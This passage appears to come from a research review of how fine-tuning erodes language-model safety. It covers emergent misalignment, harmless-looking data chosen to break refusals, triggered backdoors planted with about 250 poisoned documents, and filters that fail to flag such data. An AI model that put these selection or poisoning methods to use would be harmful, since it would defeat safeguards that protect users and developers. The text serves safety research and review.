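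A further objection is that fine-tuning damages the restraint developers trained into these models, letting the rougher language of the pretraining text come through, rather than making the models malicious. *Replicating the Emergent Misalignment model suggests it is unfiltered, not unaligned* describes a test in which GPT-4o, judging whether answers came from a person or a language model, rated the insecure-code model's answers as human far more often than those of ordinary GPT-4o. Loss of ability could also play a part. The Ministral model that changed most in the study by Domingues and colleagues also lost 6.7 percentage points on tests of capability.

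Betley and colleagues have some evidence against this explanation. They fine-tuned one version of a Qwen base model on insecure code and another on secure code. Base models trained this way answer everything with code, so the team placed each question inside a programming template. The insecure-code version gave misaligned answers at a high rate, and the secure-code version did not. The base model had no safety training to lose, so lost restraint cannot account for the difference. The team warns that misaligned answers are hard to distinguish from insecure code in this setting, so the exact rates are uncertain.

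Surface features of the data, such as answer length, can also make a repair look permanent when it isn't. Rao and colleagues at first found that about 40 examples of safe financial advice were enough to repair their misaligned model, which then stayed aligned even when they trained it on the risky advice again. They later noticed that the safe answers were much longer than the risky ones. After they matched the lengths, they could misalign the repaired model again.

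### Reviewing a change by its stated purpose

A developer could honestly describe both the insecure-code and secure-code datasets as examples of programming help, so a reviewer who went by stated purpose could not tell them apart. The teaching version would sound the most worrying of the three because its users openly ask for vulnerable code, so the reviewer might single it out for scrutiny even though it did not cause the broad misalignment.

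Choosing tests by the purpose of the fine-tune would be a mistake here, because programming tests would reveal the security flaws but not the advice about hitmen. A standard set of harmful requests might also miss the change. Rao and colleagues saw no strong sign of misalignment on StrongREJECT, which fits the earlier finding that insecure-code models typically still refuse such requests. Betley and colleagues also report that OpenAI's safety classifiers, which check training data automatically, did not recognise their datasets as malicious.

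It is much less clear how often this happens in ordinary updates. Betley and colleagues agree that developers who curate their data carefully are unlikely to encounter emergent misalignment. In most of these experiments, every training answer was bad, whereas a real dataset is more likely to contain a few bad answers among many good ones. Wang and colleagues report that broad misalignment appeared only when at least 75 percent of the examples were insecure code, or at least 25 percent were bad medical advice. A handful of mistakes in a large dataset would fall far below those levels.

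Language models also generated most of the datasets. Wang and colleagues trained models on incorrect answers written by people, and this caused broad misalignment, but many of the misaligned models' answers were also incoherent.

Two results suggest that fine-tuning on harmless data can still make a model misaligned. Gupta and colleagues fine-tuned an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on statements of unpopular taste, such as liking bad music, and found that 5.9 percent of its coherent answers were misaligned. Fine-tuning on crude but harmless toilet humour gave a rate of 4.5 percent. Gupta and colleagues treat these figures as a baseline for what any unusual training data might do, which makes a rate of a few percent in other studies hard to interpret.

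Zhang and colleagues took chemistry questions from Stack Overflow, where users vote on answers, and fine-tuned models separately on the least popular and most popular answer to each question. The unpopular answers caused more misalignment, but the popular ones also caused some, whereas good answers caused almost none in the study by Domingues and colleagues. One possible explanation is that forum posts differ in style from a model's usual answers. A developer could accurately describe a fine-tune on the most popular answers as an update to the model's knowledge of chemistry.

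## Experiments that vary the examples and the amount of training separately

Ten harmful pairs can damage a model's safety more than all of Alpaca does, but the two datasets differ in both content and size, so comparing them can't show which one is responsible. Some researchers have therefore changed the examples while keeping the amount of training fixed, and others have kept the examples and changed the number of steps, the learning rate or the model.

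### One hundred harmless examples

He, Xia and Henderson (2024), in *What is in Your Safe Data?*, studied why fine-tuning on harmless data sometimes weakens a model's refusals. They filtered Alpaca and Dolly by keyword to remove openly harmful examples and examples that teach refusal. They then scored the remaining examples by similarity to ten known harmful ones, comparing either the model's internal representation of the text or the change in weights that each example would cause (its gradient). They fine-tuned Llama-2-7b-Chat on the 100 highest-scoring examples and, for comparison, on 100 random ones. Each run took 25 steps (five passes through the data in batches of 20).

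The table shows the percentage of 520 harmful requests that the model answered with clearly harmful help after fine-tuning, averaged over five runs. Before fine-tuning, the figure was 0%.

| Training data | From Alpaca | From Dolly |
|---|---|---|
| 100 lowest-scoring examples (gradient) | 3.8 | 17.5 |
| 100 random examples | 13.0 | 8.2 |
| 100 highest-scoring examples (gradient) | 66.5 | 53.3 |
| 100 highest-scoring examples (representation) | 71.0 | 31.8 |
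| The whole dataset, one pass | 34.6 | 44.8 |

With Alpaca, changing which examples were used changed the attack success rate from 3.8 to 71.0 percent, although the number of examples, passes and steps stayed the same. The most damaging set of harmless examples produced a slightly higher rate than 100 openly harmful examples, which gave 65.8 percent. The scores used to choose examples worked less well on Dolly, where the lowest-scoring examples did more damage than random ones.

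Fine-tuning on all of Alpaca, about 52,000 examples before filtering, did only half as much damage to safety as fine-tuning on the most harmful selection of 100 examples. The model saw 500 examples in the smaller run, counting repeats, so the more harmful fine-tune used roughly a hundredth of the training. This comparison is less clean than the others because the full-dataset run also used larger batches.

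A reviewer would have found little to object to in the chosen examples. Many were lists, bullet points or mathematics questions, and random mathematics examples harmed safety more than random examples from the general datasets. He and colleagues chose the examples using the 7-billion-parameter Llama, but the same examples also weakened safety in other models, including the 13-billion-parameter version.

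In *Benign Samples Matter! Fine-tuning On Outlier Benign Samples Severely Breaks Safety*, Guan, Hu and colleagues (2025) reached a similar result with 100 statistical outliers from harmless datasets. Fine-tuning on these samples severely weakened safety. The attack transferred well across seven models, and most existing defences failed to stop it.

In both studies, the chosen examples had different answers from the random ones. Wang, Hu and colleagues (2026) kept the answers the same in *Safety Offset Learning*. They made nine versions of a harmless dataset that differed only in a few words added to the instructions, and fine-tuned an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on each for 300 steps. Attack success rates afterward ranged from 5 to 69 percent. They trained on each version only once, so small differences between versions could be due to chance, but a 64-point gap is unlikely to be.

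Wang and colleagues propose that if the original model tends to refuse an instruction, even a harmless one, training it to answer teaches it to override a refusal, and under some conditions this habit extends to harmful requests. In a further test, they built four sets of 100 examples with the same answers and training budget. Average harmfulness, on a scale from 1 to 5, rose from 1.07 for the set the original model refused least often to 2.03 for the set it refused most often. Two models that tend to refuse different instructions could therefore respond differently to training on the same harmless examples.

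### Selecting from one set of bad advice

The same approach works for emergent misalignment. In *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice*, Paulo, Jaburi and colleagues (2026) used three of the OpenAI datasets mentioned earlier, in which every answer gives wrong advice about cars, careers or education. If all these answers contributed equally to misalignment, it would not matter which ones a developer left out.

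The team gave each example an influence score, which estimates how much the example contributes to a given behaviour of the trained model. To test the scores, it fine-tuned OLMo 3, a 7-billion-parameter model, on different selections of examples. It repeated the fine-tuning twelve times for each selection, with different random seeds, and asked the resulting models 44 open questions. The approximate figures for career advice are as follows.

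| Training data | Examples | Misaligned answers |
|---|---|---|
| Full set | 5,900 | 45 percent |
| Full set without the most influential fifth | 4,720 | 40 percent |
| Full set without the least influential fifth | 4,720 | Almost 55 percent |
| Random 5 percent | 295 | Slightly more than the full set |
| 5 percent chosen to raise misalignment | 295 | Up to 60 percent |
| 5 percent chosen to lower misalignment | 295 | 20 percent |

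So training on 295 examples can do more damage than training on the full set of 5,900 they come from. In batches of 16, training takes 19 steps on the small set and 369 on the full set, so the more harmful fine-tune used about a twentieth of the compute. Even 295 examples chosen at random did slightly more damage than the full set. Paulo and colleagues note that the misalignment rate fell as they added data, but they don't explain why.

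One pass over 1 percent of the data, or 59 examples, caused little misalignment. That run lasted only four steps, and the learning rate normally took ten to reach its full value, so the model may have barely changed. When the team repeated 59 examples until the number of steps matched a full run, the most influential examples produced most of the full run's misalignment rate, while the least influential barely raised the rate. With very little data, the harm depended on both the number of steps and the choice of examples.

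Some of the difference between examples comes from how well they teach the task itself. A model trained on the least influential fifth of the data gave bad career advice just under 80 percent of the time, compared with about 95 percent for a model trained on the full set.

People can see only part of what makes an example influential. In one of the most influential examples, a digital strategist asks about marketing courses, and the answer recommends avoiding formal education and posting on social media at random. In one of the least influential, a software engineer with 14 years' experience asks for an advanced course and gets a beginner's course. The influential answers tended to be more overconfident and more obviously wrong, but the correlation was only moderate. The link with obvious errors also fits poorly with the OpenAI group's result that subtle errors do slightly more harm than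 obvious ones. Selecting data by a language model's ratings of such qualities changed the misalignment rate less than selecting it by influence scores. An example's length and the model's training loss on it (how poorly the model predicts the answer) were also little help in predicting its effect.

Paulo and colleagues also tried an ordinary safety filter, WildGuard, which classifies requests and answers as harmful or safe. It labelled every example harmful, so the team ranked the examples by the filter's confidence. Removing the fifth of examples rated most harmful did not significantly change the misalignment rate, and removing the fifth rated least harmful raised it only to about 47 percent.

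WildGuard did much better on a mixture of half good and half bad advice, scoring 0.9998 at telling the two apart (0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect), compared with 0.917 for influence scores. Yet removing the most influential fifth of the mixture lowered misalignment slightly more than removing the fifth that WildGuard rated worst, even though WildGuard's fifth contained more bad advice. A filter can therefore be very good at finding bad examples and still miss those that contribute most to misalignment.

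The ranking of examples also depends on the model. When Paulo and colleagues scored the same examples for different models, the rankings for car advice usually correlated at 0.3 to 0.6, and some of those for careers and education correlated negatively. Rankings for two copies of one model trained with different seeds correlated at 0.75 to 0.85. Choosing OLMo's data with another model's scores still changed the misalignment rate, but generally by less than using OLMo's own scores.

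This is compatible with the transfer that He et al. and Guan et al. report, because a set of examples chosen for one model can still harm another without being the most harmful set for it. A reviewer therefore has good reason to suspect a dataset that damaged another model, but a clean result on one model is weaker evidence about the next.

To compute the scores, the researchers first trained a model on the full dataset and sampled its misaligned answers. This is a practical drawback because the scores explain damage only after it has happened. Whether developers could use similar scores to predict damage in advance is a separate question.

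### Equal-sized datasets for different tasks

In *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods*, Askin, Ustaomeroglu and colleagues (2026) compared twelve datasets of the same size, one for each combination of three subjects (medicine, finance and sports) and four tasks (giving advice, tutoring, criticising and summarising). Each dataset had about 4,100 training prompts with harmful answers. They fine-tuned models of 7 to 14 billion parameters on each dataset and tested them on all twelve combinations and on 240 prompts from 29 other subjects.

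Misalignment spread from every dataset, but to different degrees. It usually spread most strongly to prompts with the same task, and changing the subject made less difference. For example, models trained on harmful tutoring gave many more misaligned tutoring answers than models trained on harmful criticism, whatever the subject. Misalignment also spread strongly between advice and tutoring, possibly because both give the model more room than a summary does to tell the user directly what to do.

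The researchers checked this pattern with an artificial language, where they could set the similarity of tasks and subjects exactly. They trained a small model from scratch and gave each task two valid kinds of answer, one of which stood for "misaligned". Task similarity again mattered more than subject similarity. Misalignment spread further from tasks the model had learned well before the fine-tune than from tasks that were hard for it. Because the artificial answers have no meaning, the experiment shows how a learned habit spreads but does not measure harm.

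Askin and colleagues also found that the match between datasets matters much less when repairing a misaligned model. Fine-tuning on good answers from nearly any of the twelve combinations brought the model's misalignment close to zero. The same number of examples can therefore increase or reduce misalignment, and how broadly a harmful dataset affects a model depends on the dataset's task. Li and colleagues' results with rewritten datasets, which changed the format of bad advice but kept its content, support the same conclusion.

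### The same insecure code in thirteen models

Schreiber and Goldstein (2026), in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, tested whether more training on the same examples does more harm. They fine-tuned GPT-4o and twelve open models with 4 billion to 671 billion parameters on the insecure code from the original experiments. They trained the open models for one pass through 5,400 examples in batches of 128, or about 40 steps. As a control, they trained a second copy of each model on secure code.

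Schreiber and Goldstein had the models complete 240 sentences, such as one that begins with someone betraying the speaker's trust, instead of relying on the usual eight questions. Another language model scored each completion from 0 to 10. They counted a model as emergently misaligned only if its insecure-code version scored significantly worse than its secure-code version. They also trained the open models again with a second random seed.

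Only two of the twelve open models, DeepSeek-V3.1 and Qwen3-235B, became misaligned with both random seeds. Three more did so with only one. Training on the same examples for the same number of steps therefore had a large effect on some models and none on others.

GPT-4o became misaligned again. On the original eight questions, 7.5 percent of its answers were misaligned, compared with 20 percent in the experiments by Betley and colleagues.

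Larger models tended to be affected more, with a correlation of 0.67 between parameter count and effect size. Schreiber and Goldstein caution that the correlation is based on 13 models and depends on including those above 200 billion parameters. Domingues and colleagues found no clear relationship with model size.

### When the misalignment appears

Schreiber and Goldstein saved copies of each open model during training and looked for the last copy that showed no significant misalignment. They also measured how much of its final skill at writing insecure code the model had acquired by then. The table covers the seven runs that ended in misalignment. Multiplying each step number by the batch size of 128 gives the number of examples the model had been trained on.

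| Model | Last safe step | Examples seen | Share of skill learned |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.1, first seed | 8 | 1,024 | 93 percent |
| DeepSeek-V3.1, second seed | 8 | 1,024 | 100 percent |
| Qwen3-235B, first seed | 24 | 3,072 | 97 percent |
| Qwen3-235B, second seed | 12 | 1,536 | 75 percent |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 28 | 3,584 | 87 percent |
| Qwen3-30B-Base | 32 | 4,096 | 100 percent |
| DeepSeek-V3.1-Base | 36 | 4,608 | 98 percent |

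The amount of training mattered a great deal in each of these runs, because the model was safe earlier in training and misaligned later. But the change came anywhere from about 1,000 to 4,600 examples into training, and for Qwen3-235B that number halved when only the seed changed. No single threshold on the number of examples would have separated the safe copies from the misaligned ones without also flagging many harmless runs.

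Since the models learned most of the skill before they became misaligned, Schreiber and Goldstein argue that developers can avoid emergent misalignment by stopping training early. In five of the seven runs, the last safe checkpoint had at least 90 percent of the final skill.

Betley and colleagues had already considered early stopping as a remedy. They trained a 32-billion-parameter Qwen coding model for around 300 steps and tested it every 10 steps, using five seeds for each dataset. The secure-code and insecure-code versions began to differ in misalignment after about 40 steps. Their coding behaviour diverged earlier and kept changing afterward. They concluded that coding behaviour and misalignment are not linked in a way that would make early stopping a simple fix.

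Both groups saw the skill appear before the misalignment, but they disagree about whether the gap is wide enough to be useful. Some of the disagreement may come from how they measured misalignment. Betley and colleagues tracked the probability that the model assigned to misaligned answers, which can shift before the model gives many such answers. Schreiber and Goldstein called a copy safe when 720 completions revealed no significant difference, so they could have missed a small change. The two groups also trained different models for different numbers of steps, and the amount of data in a step depends on the batch size.

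Schreiber and Goldstein's own results limit the case for early stopping in two ways. The first is that whether it works depends on the data. When they fine-tuned the same twelve open models on reckless medical advice, all twelve became misaligned. The last safe copy, where there was one, came at step 4 or earlier, after at most 512 examples, and no model had learned 90 percent of the task by then. Paulo and colleagues likewise found that 295 examples of bad advice were enough to cause misalignment. It makes sense that bad medical advice offers no safe interval, because it directly teaches the kind of harm that the test measures.

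The other limit is that early stopping sometimes only hides the problem. The researchers gave early-stopped models instructions designed to bring out bad behaviour, such as telling them to be evil. Under that instruction, the early-stopped DeepSeek-V3.1 gave misaligned answers 45 percent of the time, fairly close to the 36 percent of the version trained on secure code and far below the 74 percent of the fully trained one. Early-stopped Qwen3-235B would have passed an ordinary test, but across several such instructions it gave misaligned answers 43 to 48 percent of the time, much nearer to the fully trained version (52 to 53 percent) than to the secure-code version (21 to 27 percent).

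Misalignment and truthfulness can also worsen at different times. In one run with Llama-3.1-70B, answers to TruthfulQA deteriorated by step 12, before the model got measurably better at writing insecure code, so stopping early could not have helped.

Longer training can weaken a defence that works at first. *BLOCK-EM* (2026) describes a method that restrains selected internal features of the model during fine-tuning. The method worked during a single pass through the data, but misalignment eventually returned when training continued for several passes. Someone who tested it only after one pass would have overestimated its effectiveness.

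The number of steps may matter mainly because it determines how thoroughly a model learns the data. Zhang and colleagues found that, for a given model and dataset, misalignment usually rose as the training loss fell. They then fine-tuned a Qwen model on risky financial advice, using several schedules for raising and lowering the learning rate. No schedule produced a clearly better-aligned model at the same loss. In some other runs, the loss dropped quickly and then levelled off, so they learned little from further steps.

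Changes in a model's internal representations are a less dependable sign of changes in its alignment. Rao and colleagues found that the drift in their model's representations rose and fell throughout training, whether the model was becoming more or less aligned.

### A lower learning rate with the same data

OpenAI's fine-tuning service returns only the finished model, so Schreiber and Goldstein could not stop GPT-4o's training early. Instead, they lowered the learning rate to 3 percent of the default. The gap in alignment between the insecure-code and secure-code versions shrank from 2.38 points to 0.56 on the ten-point scale, while the model kept 97.7 percent of its skill at the task.

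Two fine-tunes of the same size by every measure can therefore differ fourfold in the misalignment they cause. The researchers tried only one reduced rate on one closed model, so the best setting for other models is unknown. Zhang and colleagues, by contrast, could not find a schedule that separated learning the task from becoming misaligned. The most likely reason for the difference is again the data, since risky financial advice, unlike insecure code, is close to the behaviour under test.

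### Backdoors and the number of poisoned examples

Ordinary fine-tunes often mix data from several sources, and a few harmful examples may be hidden among many good ones. If those examples plant a backdoor, adding more good data hardly weakens it.

In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025), Souly, Rando and colleagues trained 72 models of 600 million to 13 billion parameters from scratch. They scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents through the training text. Each document contained a trigger followed by gibberish, to train the model to produce gibberish whenever the trigger appeared. One hundred documents were too few, but 250 worked at every model size. The largest models were trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. For the 13-billion-parameter model, the 250 documents made up 0.00016 percent of the training tokens.

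The researchers then fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to refuse harmful requests unless a trigger followed them, mixing the poisoned examples into between 1,000 and 100,000 ordinary ones. The attack success rate depended on the number of poisoned examples and barely on the amount of ordinary data. GPT-3.5 Turbo behaved the same way. In batches of 32, 1,000 ordinary examples alone would take about 31 steps and 100,000 would take 3,125, so the total size of the fine-tune could grow about a hundredfold with almost no change in its harm.

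A size threshold would flag the largest of these fine-tunes and exempt the smallest, even though both contain the same backdoor. Without the trigger, the models behaved normally.

The attack's success depends on more than the number of poisoned examples. When many poisoned examples fell into the same batch, the attack needed more of them in total, perhaps because the model has to take a certain number of separate training steps on poisoned data. In experiments on continued pretraining, further training on clean text gradually weakened the backdoor. Souly and colleagues studied only simple backdoors and did not test whether one planted in pretraining would survive a developer's full safety training.

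Emergent misalignment depends instead on the share of bad examples, as in the OpenAI experiments described earlier. The difference may arise because a trigger lets the model learn two separate habits, so clean examples don't contradict the poisoned ones. Without a trigger, good and bad answers push the same behaviour in opposite directions.

Wang and colleagues' harmless but damaging data falls somewhere between the two. With the total fixed at 1,000 examples, raising the share of damaging ones from 10 to 100 percent increased the attack success rate from 11 to 94 percent, and most of the increase came after the share passed 70 percent. But when the team kept all 1,000 damaging examples and added up to 2,000 ordinary ones, the rate stayed at 79 percent or higher in all but one mixture. These rates count any answer without a refusal phrase as a success, so they overstate the harm. The average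 harmfulness score was at most 2.47 out of 5.

A reviewer who wanted to judge safety impact by quantity would therefore have to count the harmful examples to assess the risk of a backdoor, and estimate their share of the data to assess the risk of emergent misalignment. The reviewer couldn't get either figure from the total number of examples.

### How much safety training came before

The same fine-tune can also do more or less damage depending on what the model learned earlier. Perin, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *LoX*, gave copies of Llama-2-7B different amounts of safety training, from 22,500 to 65,600 examples, and then fine-tuned each copy on the same set of mathematics problems. Afterward, the copy with the least safety training complied with 33 of 100 harmful requests, and the copy with the most complied with 15. The amount of earlier safety training predicted safety here, but a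 threshold based on the size of the fine-tune leaves it out.

Perin and colleagues also ran five different fine-tunes on a single model, the copy with the most safety training, and the two smallest datasets led to the highest attack success rates. Ten examples that gave the model an obedient identity led to a rate of 84.3 percent, and 100 openly harmful examples to 63 percent. The much larger Dolly, Alpaca and mathematics datasets led to 52, 32 and 11 percent, respectively.

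They then strengthened the effect of the safety training by adjusting the weights directly, with no further training. With the same datasets, the rate fell from 63 to 9 percent for the 100 harmful examples and from 52 to 7 percent for Dolly.

Schreiber and Goldstein found an apparently opposite pattern, in which models that started out better aligned lost more alignment when fine-tuned on insecure code (correlation −0.60). But they were comparing different models, and a model with a higher starting score can drop by more points. Starting alignment did not predict how much more harm insecure code did than secure code (correlation −0.15). Perin and colleagues varied the amount of safety training within one model, so their experiment better tests whether more safety training gives protection, although it covers only a single small model from 2023.

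### Size within one recipe and across recipes

The results are consistent when the comparisons are considered separately. A recipe here means the combination of data source, starting model and training settings. In an invented example, a reviewer sees updates from three recipes, and the attack success rates after each update, in percent, are as follows.

| Recipe | 100 examples | 1,000 examples | 10,000 examples |
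|---|---|---|---|
| A: harmless-looking data that weakens refusals | 20 | 60 | 70 |
| B: general instructions and answers | 2 | 10 | 30 |
| C: corrections to date formats | 0.1 | 0.5 | 1 |

Within each recipe, more examples always mean more harm. A developer who used only recipe B could therefore reasonably use the number of examples to decide when to test.

Suppose the reviewer receives 100 examples of A, 1,000 of B and 10,000 of C. The attack success rates are 20, 10 and 1 percent, so the larger updates here are the less harmful ones. A rule that required review only for updates with at least 10,000 examples would send C, the date formats, to review and exempt the other two.

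That selection is deliberately awkward, so a broader comparison uses every pair of updates in the table that differ in both recipe and size. The larger update is more harmful in 10 of these 18 pairs, or 56 percent, compared with the 50 percent expected by chance.

How poorly size predicts harm depends on how much recipes differ in their effect per example. If A, B and C had nearly the same effect per example, the larger update would usually be more harmful. The experiments with fixed amounts suggest that the differences can be very large, since 100 examples from Alpaca gave results from 3.8 to 71.0 percent, but He and colleagues were deliberately looking for those extremes. Updates that a company makes with one model, one training setup and similar data from month to month may differ much less, and for them a size limit based on the company's own test results could be informative. The company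 would need to recheck the limit whenever the model, the settings or the source of the data changed.

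## Theory of why a small change to the weights can have a large effect

There are several theories of why some fine-tunes do much more harm per example than others. A common one is that a model's safety is very sensitive to weight changes in a few directions and barely affected by changes in the rest. A small change in a sensitive direction can then do more damage than a large change in another direction.

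### Sensitive directions

A direction here means a fixed pattern of changes to the weights, such as raising one weight by two units for every unit by which another falls. A model with a billion weights has a billion independent directions. For small changes to a well-aligned model, a simple formula approximates the harm:

safety loss ≈ ½ Δθᵀ F Δθ

Δθ is the list of changes to all the weights. The Fisher information matrix, F, measures how strongly the model's safe answers respond to those changes. *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse* (Springer, Lee and colleagues, 2026) defines safety loss as the fall in the average log-probability that the model gives to ideal answers, such as refusals of harmful requests.

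The directions can be chosen so that each has a single sensitivity of its own. The formula then means squaring the distance moved along each direction, multiplying by that direction's sensitivity, adding up the results and halving the total. Suppose one direction has a sensitivity of 100 and another has a sensitivity of 0.01:

0.1 along the first direction: ½ × 100 × 0.1² = 0.5

0.1 along the second direction: ½ × 0.01 × 0.1² = 0.00005

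1 along the second direction: ½ × 0.01 × 1² = 0.005

A loss of 0.5 means the probability of a typical ideal answer falls to about 61 percent of its former value, while a loss of 0.005 leaves it at 99.5 percent. To do as much harm as the first step, a fine-tune would have to move the weights by 10 along the second direction, a hundred times as far.

Measurements suggest that real models are uneven in this way. The full table F is too large to compute for a model with billions of weights, so Springer and colleagues approximated it one part of the model at a time, using 100 safe answers. In each part, sensitivity was high in a few directions and fell steeply after them. *When Safety Routing Breaks* (Guo, Chen et al., 2026) compared refusals with answers to science questions. On average, the most sensitive direction in each part of the model accounted for 49 percent of the measured sensitivity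 for refusals and 27 percent for science answers.

### Why random changes should be harmless

If only a few directions are sensitive, a fine-tune for an unrelated task might be expected to miss them. Springer and colleagues prove a version of this for random changes. In a model with n weights, a random step of length η has an expected safety loss of about:

η² × (sum of all sensitivities) / 2n

Suppose a model has a billion weights, with a sensitivity of 100 in 1,000 directions and zero in the rest. A random step of length 0.1 raises the loss by an average of 0.0000005. A step of the same length along a sensitive direction raises it by 0.5, a million times as much.

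Real fine-tunes on harmless data often do far more damage than this, so their changes can't be random. Training moves the weights in whatever direction most reduces the error on the fine-tuning data, and that direction may overlap with the sensitive ones. If they overlap from the first step, the weights move along the sensitive directions at a steady rate, and the safety loss grows with the square of training time. Data that directly teaches a model to comply with harmful requests probably creates this overlap from the first step.

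The effect of harmless data on safety is harder to explain, because the first steps of training on it may run almost at right angles to every sensitive direction. Springer and colleagues argue that training can still curve towards those directions later.

### How training can curve towards a sensitive direction

An invented example with two weights shows how this happens. The weight w has a safety sensitivity of 0.01 and the weight s has a sensitivity of 100. Both start at 0, and the error on the fine-tuning task is:

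error = −w − s × w

At the start, w is 0, so s × w is 0 for any s, and changing s alone doesn't reduce the error. Training therefore moves only the harmless weight w. Once w is above 0, raising s also reduces the error, so training starts to move s as well. After a short training time t, w is about t and s is about t²/2.

| Training time | w | s | Safety loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.005 | 0.0013 |
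| 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.02 | 0.020 |
| 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.08 | 0.32 |

Someone who checked the direction of the first step would have found no movement along s. For the same reason, Springer and colleagues expect defences to fail if they block only the directions that were sensitive when training began.

In a real model, g stands for the gradient of the fine-tuning error, which training moves against, and ∇g describes how that gradient changes as the weights move. Early in training, the total change in the weights is approximately:

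Δθ ≈ −t × g + ½ t² × (∇g) g

The first term is the direction in which the weights first move. The second is how their path curves, which can be towards a sensitive direction even when the first term doesn't point towards one.

### The fourth-power result

Springer and colleagues prove that this bending causes a minimum amount of harm when three conditions hold:

- a few directions contain nearly all the sensitivity;
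- the initial gradient overlaps with those directions by no more than a small amount, ε;
- the bend pushes the weights into those directions with a strength of at least γ.

Two theorems lead to the result. Let m be the distance moved in the sensitive directions, with each part of the movement multiplied by the square root of its sensitivity. The first theorem gives the cost of that movement:

safety loss ≥ ½ m² − an error that grows with the cube of the total movement

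The second gives the movement that training produces:

m ≥ ½ γ t² − a term proportional to ε t − an error that grows with t³

Leaving out the smaller terms and putting the second line into the first gives:

safety loss ≥ ½ × (½ γ t²)² = γ² t⁴ / 8

The coupling γ is measured in the same weighted units as m, so it already includes the sensitivity F. The paper's combined result, as printed, has an extra factor for sensitivity, which would count it twice. The proof in the appendix ends with γ²t⁴, without that factor. In the two-weight example, the bend along s is 1 and the square root of the sensitivity along s is 10, so γ is 10. At time 0.2, the formula gives 100 × 0.0016 / 8 = 0.02, which matches the table.

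The bound grows with the fourth power of training time, so doubling the time multiplies the bound by 16, and tripling it multiplies the bound by 81. A model could therefore seem unaffected for a while and then deteriorate quickly, even though the underlying curve is smooth.

The bound can't be calculated from training time alone, because it also depends on γ, which varies with the model and the data. If one task has a γ of 10 and another has a γ of 1, the first has a bound 100 times as high after the same training time. The second would need to train about 3.2 times as long to reach the first task's bound. For plain gradient descent, training time in the theorem is roughly the number of steps multiplied by the learning rate, so neither the number of examples nor the number of FLOP determines it.

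γ is also hard to obtain. Springer and colleagues propose estimating it before training to assess risk, but they did not measure it in their experiments because the second-order calculation takes too much compute for large models. They tested whether sensitivity is concentrated in a few directions and whether a simpler measure, the Overlap Score, tracks harm, but not whether harm grows with the fourth power of time.

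### What the result assumes

The main proof assumes that the model starts out perfectly aligned, meaning that its answers match the ideal ones exactly. Real models don't meet this standard. The Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct model that Guo and colleagues used complied with 6.2 percent of harmful requests before any fine-tuning. Springer and colleagues show that a weaker assumption is enough, but even that rules out any small change that would make the model noticeably safer. The theory therefore can't describe the fine-tunes that improve a model's safety with a few refusal examples.

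The formula also holds only near the starting weights, and the error terms matter at the very beginning. When t is 0.01, for example, t³ is a hundred times as large as t⁴, so an error proportional to t³ can outweigh the whole effect and leave an uninformative bound below zero. The result is useful only in a stretch of training late enough for the fourth-power term to dominate and early enough for the local formula to hold, and the two theorems don't guarantee that every fine-tune has one. The sensitive directions can also rotate as the weights change, which the appendix allows for only when the coupling is strong enough to outweigh the rotation.

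Finally, the result is a lower bound. It gives a minimum for the harm under certain conditions, so it can't show that a fine-tune is safe, and the actual harm can change very differently from the bound. Schreiber and Goldstein cut the learning rate to 3 percent of the default, which would reduce a fourth-power bound by a factor of more than a million, but the gap in alignment they measured shrank only about fourfold. Anyone who had used the fourth-power law to estimate a safe learning rate would have been badly wrong. This is consistent with the theorem, since the harm can be far above the minimum, and the experiment used a different scale and probably ran well past the earliest phase of training.

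Springer and colleagues describe the loss of alignment as inevitable when their conditions hold, but those conditions may not usually hold. In their own tests, fine-tuning a small Llama model with LoRA on either dialogue summaries or mathematics changed its harmfulness score only from 1.11 to 1.10 out of 5.

Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found more direct evidence that direction matters. In *From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring*, they tracked the weights of the 8-billion-parameter model Qwen3-8B while it trained on 5,000 examples from Dolly. To find a danger direction, they fine-tuned another copy on harmful data and compared its weights with the original ones. They found a safety direction the same way, using a copy trained to be safer. During the Dolly training, the weights moved steadily along the danger direction and hardly at all along the safety direction.

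The model's safety score fell only from about 5 to 4 during the first, fast part of the movement, then dropped below 1 after the movement slowed, so the damage was not proportional to the distance. This fits the theory's prediction that the loss starts flat and then steepens, but many other curves have the same shape. The model may also have left the region where the local formula applies by the time its score collapsed.

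### Safety training in the first few words

Another explanation is that safety training mainly affects the first few tokens of an answer. *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (Qi, Panda and colleagues, 2024) compared safety-trained versions of Llama-2 and Gemma with their base models. When both versions were given the same harmful answers, their token predictions differed much more for the first few tokens than for later ones. Llama-2-7B-Chat began 96.1 percent of its responses to harmful test requests with "I cannot" or "I apologize".

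Those opening words have a large effect on the rest of the answer. The Llama base model gave harmful answers to 68.6 percent of the requests, but making it start with "I apologize, but I cannot" lowered the rate to 2.1 percent. Forcing the safety-trained model to start with the first five tokens of a harmful answer raised its rate from near zero to 42.1 percent.

Safety training can stop at the opening tokens because a model that always opens with a refusal almost never writes a harmful answer during training, so there is little to correct in later tokens. *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment* (2026) derives a similar result mathematically. Under its assumptions, safety training by gradient descent mainly changes predictions for the early tokens and leaves later ones close to the base model's.

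A fine-tune that changes only the opening words of a model's responses could therefore undo most of its safety training. Qi and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat on 100 harmful examples and found that the first tokens of its responses changed most. The attack success rate rose from 1.5 percent to 22.4 percent after two training steps, 76.4 percent after four and 87.9 percent after six.

A test of this explanation penalised changes to the first five tokens much more heavily than changes to later ones. Fine-tuning on harmful examples then produced an attack success rate of 4.6 percent, compared with 88.9 percent without the penalty. The penalty also helped when the data was harmless. Fine-tuning Llama on SAMSum, a set of dialogue summaries, raised its rate to 23.4 percent without the penalty but only to 3.2 percent with it. The model learned to summarise almost as well with the penalty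 as without it.

This is good evidence that the opening words contribute to the damage from harmless data. Such data contains no refusals, so every example trains the model to open with something else. But the opening words don't explain why one harmless dataset does more damage than another. The same SAMSum data barely affected Gemma, whose rate went from 1.8 to 2.0 percent.

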